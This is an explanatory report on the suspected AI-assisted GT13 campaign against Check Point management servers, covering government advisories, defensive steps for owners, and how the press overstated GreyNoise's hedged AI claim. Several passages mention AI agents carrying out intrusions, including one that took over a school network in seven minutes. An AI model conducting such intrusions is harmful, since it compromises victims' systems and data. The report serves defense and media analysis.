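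The first wave hit Israeli organizations, and some of those attacks destroyed data. On 2 November the attackers began scanning organizations in other countries and industries, but Check Point found no sign of destruction in this second wave. Check Point observed activity until 4 November and counted about two dozen affected customers.

These attacks could easily be confused with GT13's because both involved Check Point products and roughly two dozen victims, and they overlapped by a few days. Both intruders also targeted VMware systems, though GT13 is not known to have succeeded. GreyNoise's observations of GT13 ended on 2 November, the day the second wave of gateway attacks began.

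GreyNoise does not mention the gateway attacks, and ThreatRoundup calls them a separate campaign. The differences are also larger than the similarities. The gateway attackers came in through a staff portal and used a purpose-built hidden program, while most of the GT13 tools GreyNoise describes were scripts and common open-source programs. Israel is not among the 17 countries and territories where the victims GreyNoise identified had assets, and GreyNoise does not report that GT13 destroyed any data. The gateway attackers' tools overlapped with those of a Chinese-linked espionage group, but IntelFusions points out that an attack meant to destroy data in Israel does not fit that group's usual motive.

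According to Antipov, CVE-2026-123039 affects management servers as well as gateways, and Check Point told customers to install the November fixes on both. Someone who already has a limited account on the machine can use the flaw to take full control, but an outsider can't get in with this flaw alone.

### Government agencies

On 30 November, a week after GreyNoise's report, CISA added CVE-2026-61500 to the KEV list, with a deadline of 3 December. GT13 had used this flaw to take over its relay. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026) notes that VulnCheck had reported attempts to exploit it nearly two months before the listing. The timing suggests that GreyNoise's report prompted CISA to list the flaw, although The Hacker News reports only that CISA cited evidence of active exploitation.

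The listing gives official support to the claim that someone exploited the file server flaw, but not to the claim about AI, because the KEV list records whether attackers have used a flaw and not what tools they had.

Networks Asia calls the three-day deadline unusually short. CISA also gave agencies three days for the SmartConsole flaw in July and for the gateway flaw CVE-2026-123039, which it listed on 13 November. It gave them two weeks for a less serious flaw in the website software TYPO3, which it listed on the same day as the file server flaw. These deadlines bind only US federal civilian agencies, so most of GT13's victims probably did not have to meet them.

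CISA required agencies to install the fix and also to look for signs of a break-in, following its "Forensics Triage Requirements". Torres (2026), in *Rejetto HTTP File Server (HFS)*, reproduces the order for the file server flaw, and Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用確認の脆弱性2件に注意喚起* (2026) reports the same requirement for the gateway flaw.

Torres also writes that the file server had no verified fix, and advises owners who can't patch or isolate it to take it offline. That advice is safe but seems out of date, since the software's maker released a fix in July. ThreatRoundup gives the fixed version as 3.2.1.

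Other public bodies had issued warnings about the SmartConsole flaw itself. NHS England's *Check Point Releases Security Update for Critical Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* told health organizations that further exploitation was "likely", and GT13's activity in October confirmed this. *Critical Improper Authentication Vulnerability Idenified in Check Point SmartConsole*, from California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, lists four affected versions of the management software and adds that all earlier versions are affected too. Check Point had specified no fix for several of those earlier versions.

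US agencies were also responding to AI-enabled attacks in general. *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*, a news index, lists two articles from 1 December, one on CISA's advice for repelling attacks by AI agents and one on an FBI program called Countershift. Neither headline mentions GT13 or Check Point.

### What owners can do

GreyNoise's post helps owners recognize GT13 but gives no advice on defense, which others have provided. ThreatRoundup, whose list is the most compact, advises owners to install the fix, restrict Trusted Clients, take the server off the open internet and review the logs. If the logs show anything suspicious, it recommends replacing credentials and certificates.

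The fix comes first because it removes the faulty code. A contributor to Check Point's user forum, whom Help Net Security quoted in July, argued against waiting even if a server is not reachable from the internet: "Network restrictions reduce exposure, but they do not remove the vulnerable code."

Closing a management server to the internet makes little difference if the attacker is already inside the network, as GT13 was when it reached several management servers at Victim A. Owners also need the fixes for the flaws Check Point announced in August and September.

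If Larkfield limited Trusted Clients to its three administrators' computers, an intruder who controlled a computer in the warehouse could not exploit the login flaw from it, even if Larkfield had not yet installed the hotfix. An intruder who controlled one of the three permitted computers could still exploit the flaw, so the setting does not replace the hotfix.

Keeping the server off the internet protects it from people who scan for any vulnerable machine, as GT13 may well have done. It also gives some protection against flaws that nobody has announced yet.

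The log review is meant to show whether anyone got in before the owner took these steps. ThreatRoundup recommends looking for unscheduled scripts, policy removals and certificate operations. Larkfield, for example, would need to explain a certificate job that no administrator had requested, but not a backup that runs every night.

Rapid7 also advises owners to review the activity of administrator accounts, SmartConsole, the automation interface and login tokens. A stolen or forged login can look legitimate in the record of a single task, so it helps to check whether the administrator was at work at the time.

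All 24 captured servers returned results to the relay at around 02:17 UTC on 26 October, so each may have logged the failed certificate task or the connection shortly before or after that time. An owner could check that hour first and then work backward, preferably to before Check Point announced the login flaw in July. GT13 could have altered the logs on a server it controlled, so records kept on another machine would be more reliable.

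If the review finds something, ThreatRoundup advises treating every firewall under that server as compromised, calling Check Point's support staff, and replacing administrators' passwords and the certificates, since stolen copies would still work. Larkfield would have to remove the intruder or rebuild the server before replacing anything, because GT13 could copy the new certificates if it still had a hidden program on the server.

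All of these steps help equally whether or not GT13 used AI. Neither a person nor an AI agent can use a repaired flaw or a canceled certificate, and reviewing old logs can reveal what happened on the server regardless of who or what gave the order.

AI would matter more for detecting an attack in progress. In the PaperCut campaign, the intruder's agents took over a high school's Windows network seven minutes after getting in. If Larkfield's staff read the logs every Monday, they would be too late for almost any intruder. An administrator who was woken by an alarm and could respond within half an hour might stop a person working slowly, but not an agent working at that speed. Preventing the break-in therefore becomes more valuable as attacks get faster, although the steps stay the same.

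KBY Technologies expects more campaigns to exploit old, already patched flaws in organizations that are slow to update. That seems likely with or without AI, because exploit code for such flaws is often public. Cheap AI agents could make it worthwhile for intruders to attack smaller organizations they used to overlook.

### How the press reported the AI claim

The title of GreyNoise's report does not mention AI. AI appears in the seventh of the summary's nine points, after the words "we believe". Several news sites put AI in their headlines, including those of *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign* (Arghire, 2026), *GT13* (Paganini, 2026) and, in Russian, *Хакеры захватили 24 сервера Check Point в 17 странах* (Antipov, 2026).

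| Date | Source | AI in the headline | AI in the summary or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | GreyNoise | None | "we believe", "we suspect" |
| 24 November | Jones | "AI-enabled campaign" | "AI-enabled hacking campaign" |
| 24 November | Arghire | "AI-Assisted Campaign" | "AI-assisted campaign" |
| 25 November | The Hacker News | "Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign" | "has been using" AI-driven tools; further down, "suspected" |
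| 25 November | Paganini | "AI-Assisted Hackers" | "likely AI-assisted campaign" |
| 25 November | Antipov | Those breaking in may no longer have been people | Signs of automation at several stages |
| 25 November | ThreatRoundup | None | An assessment, "not confirmed" |
| 1 December | The Hacker News | None | "was observed using" AI-driven tools |
| 2 December | KBY Technologies | "Suspected AI-Driven Campaign" | GreyNoise "believes" it |

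A headline's accuracy depends on the strength of its claim as well as on whether it includes a word like "suspected". "AI-assisted" is a modest claim, which would be true if GT13 had asked a chatbot to write one of its scripts. "AI-driven" suggests that AI did much of the work or even directed it. Arghire's headline has no hedge, but its claim is fairly likely to be true. The Hacker News properly hedged its headline, which makes a bigger claim.

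Antipov's headline goes furthest, raising the possibility that GT13 worked without people. It too is hedged, saying only that people "may" no longer have been doing the breaking in. GreyNoise, however, had reported hands-on-keyboard activity. The summary under the headline mentions only signs of automation, which is closer to what GreyNoise saw.

The Hacker News provides the clearest example of reporting the use of AI with more certainty than GreyNoise had expressed. On 25 November it called the campaign "suspected" AI-driven in the headline but stated the use of AI as fact in the article's first sentence. Six days later, the same reporter wrote as background in a story about the KEV list that GT13 "was observed using" AI-driven tools. GreyNoise had used "observed" for the hands-on-keyboard activity and "believe" for the use of AI.

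The December sentence also places GT13's targeting of the Check Point servers "after compromising" the file server, but GreyNoise reports that GT13 already had access to them by then. As a result, an owner who doesn't run that file-sharing software could wrongly conclude that the campaign doesn't affect them.
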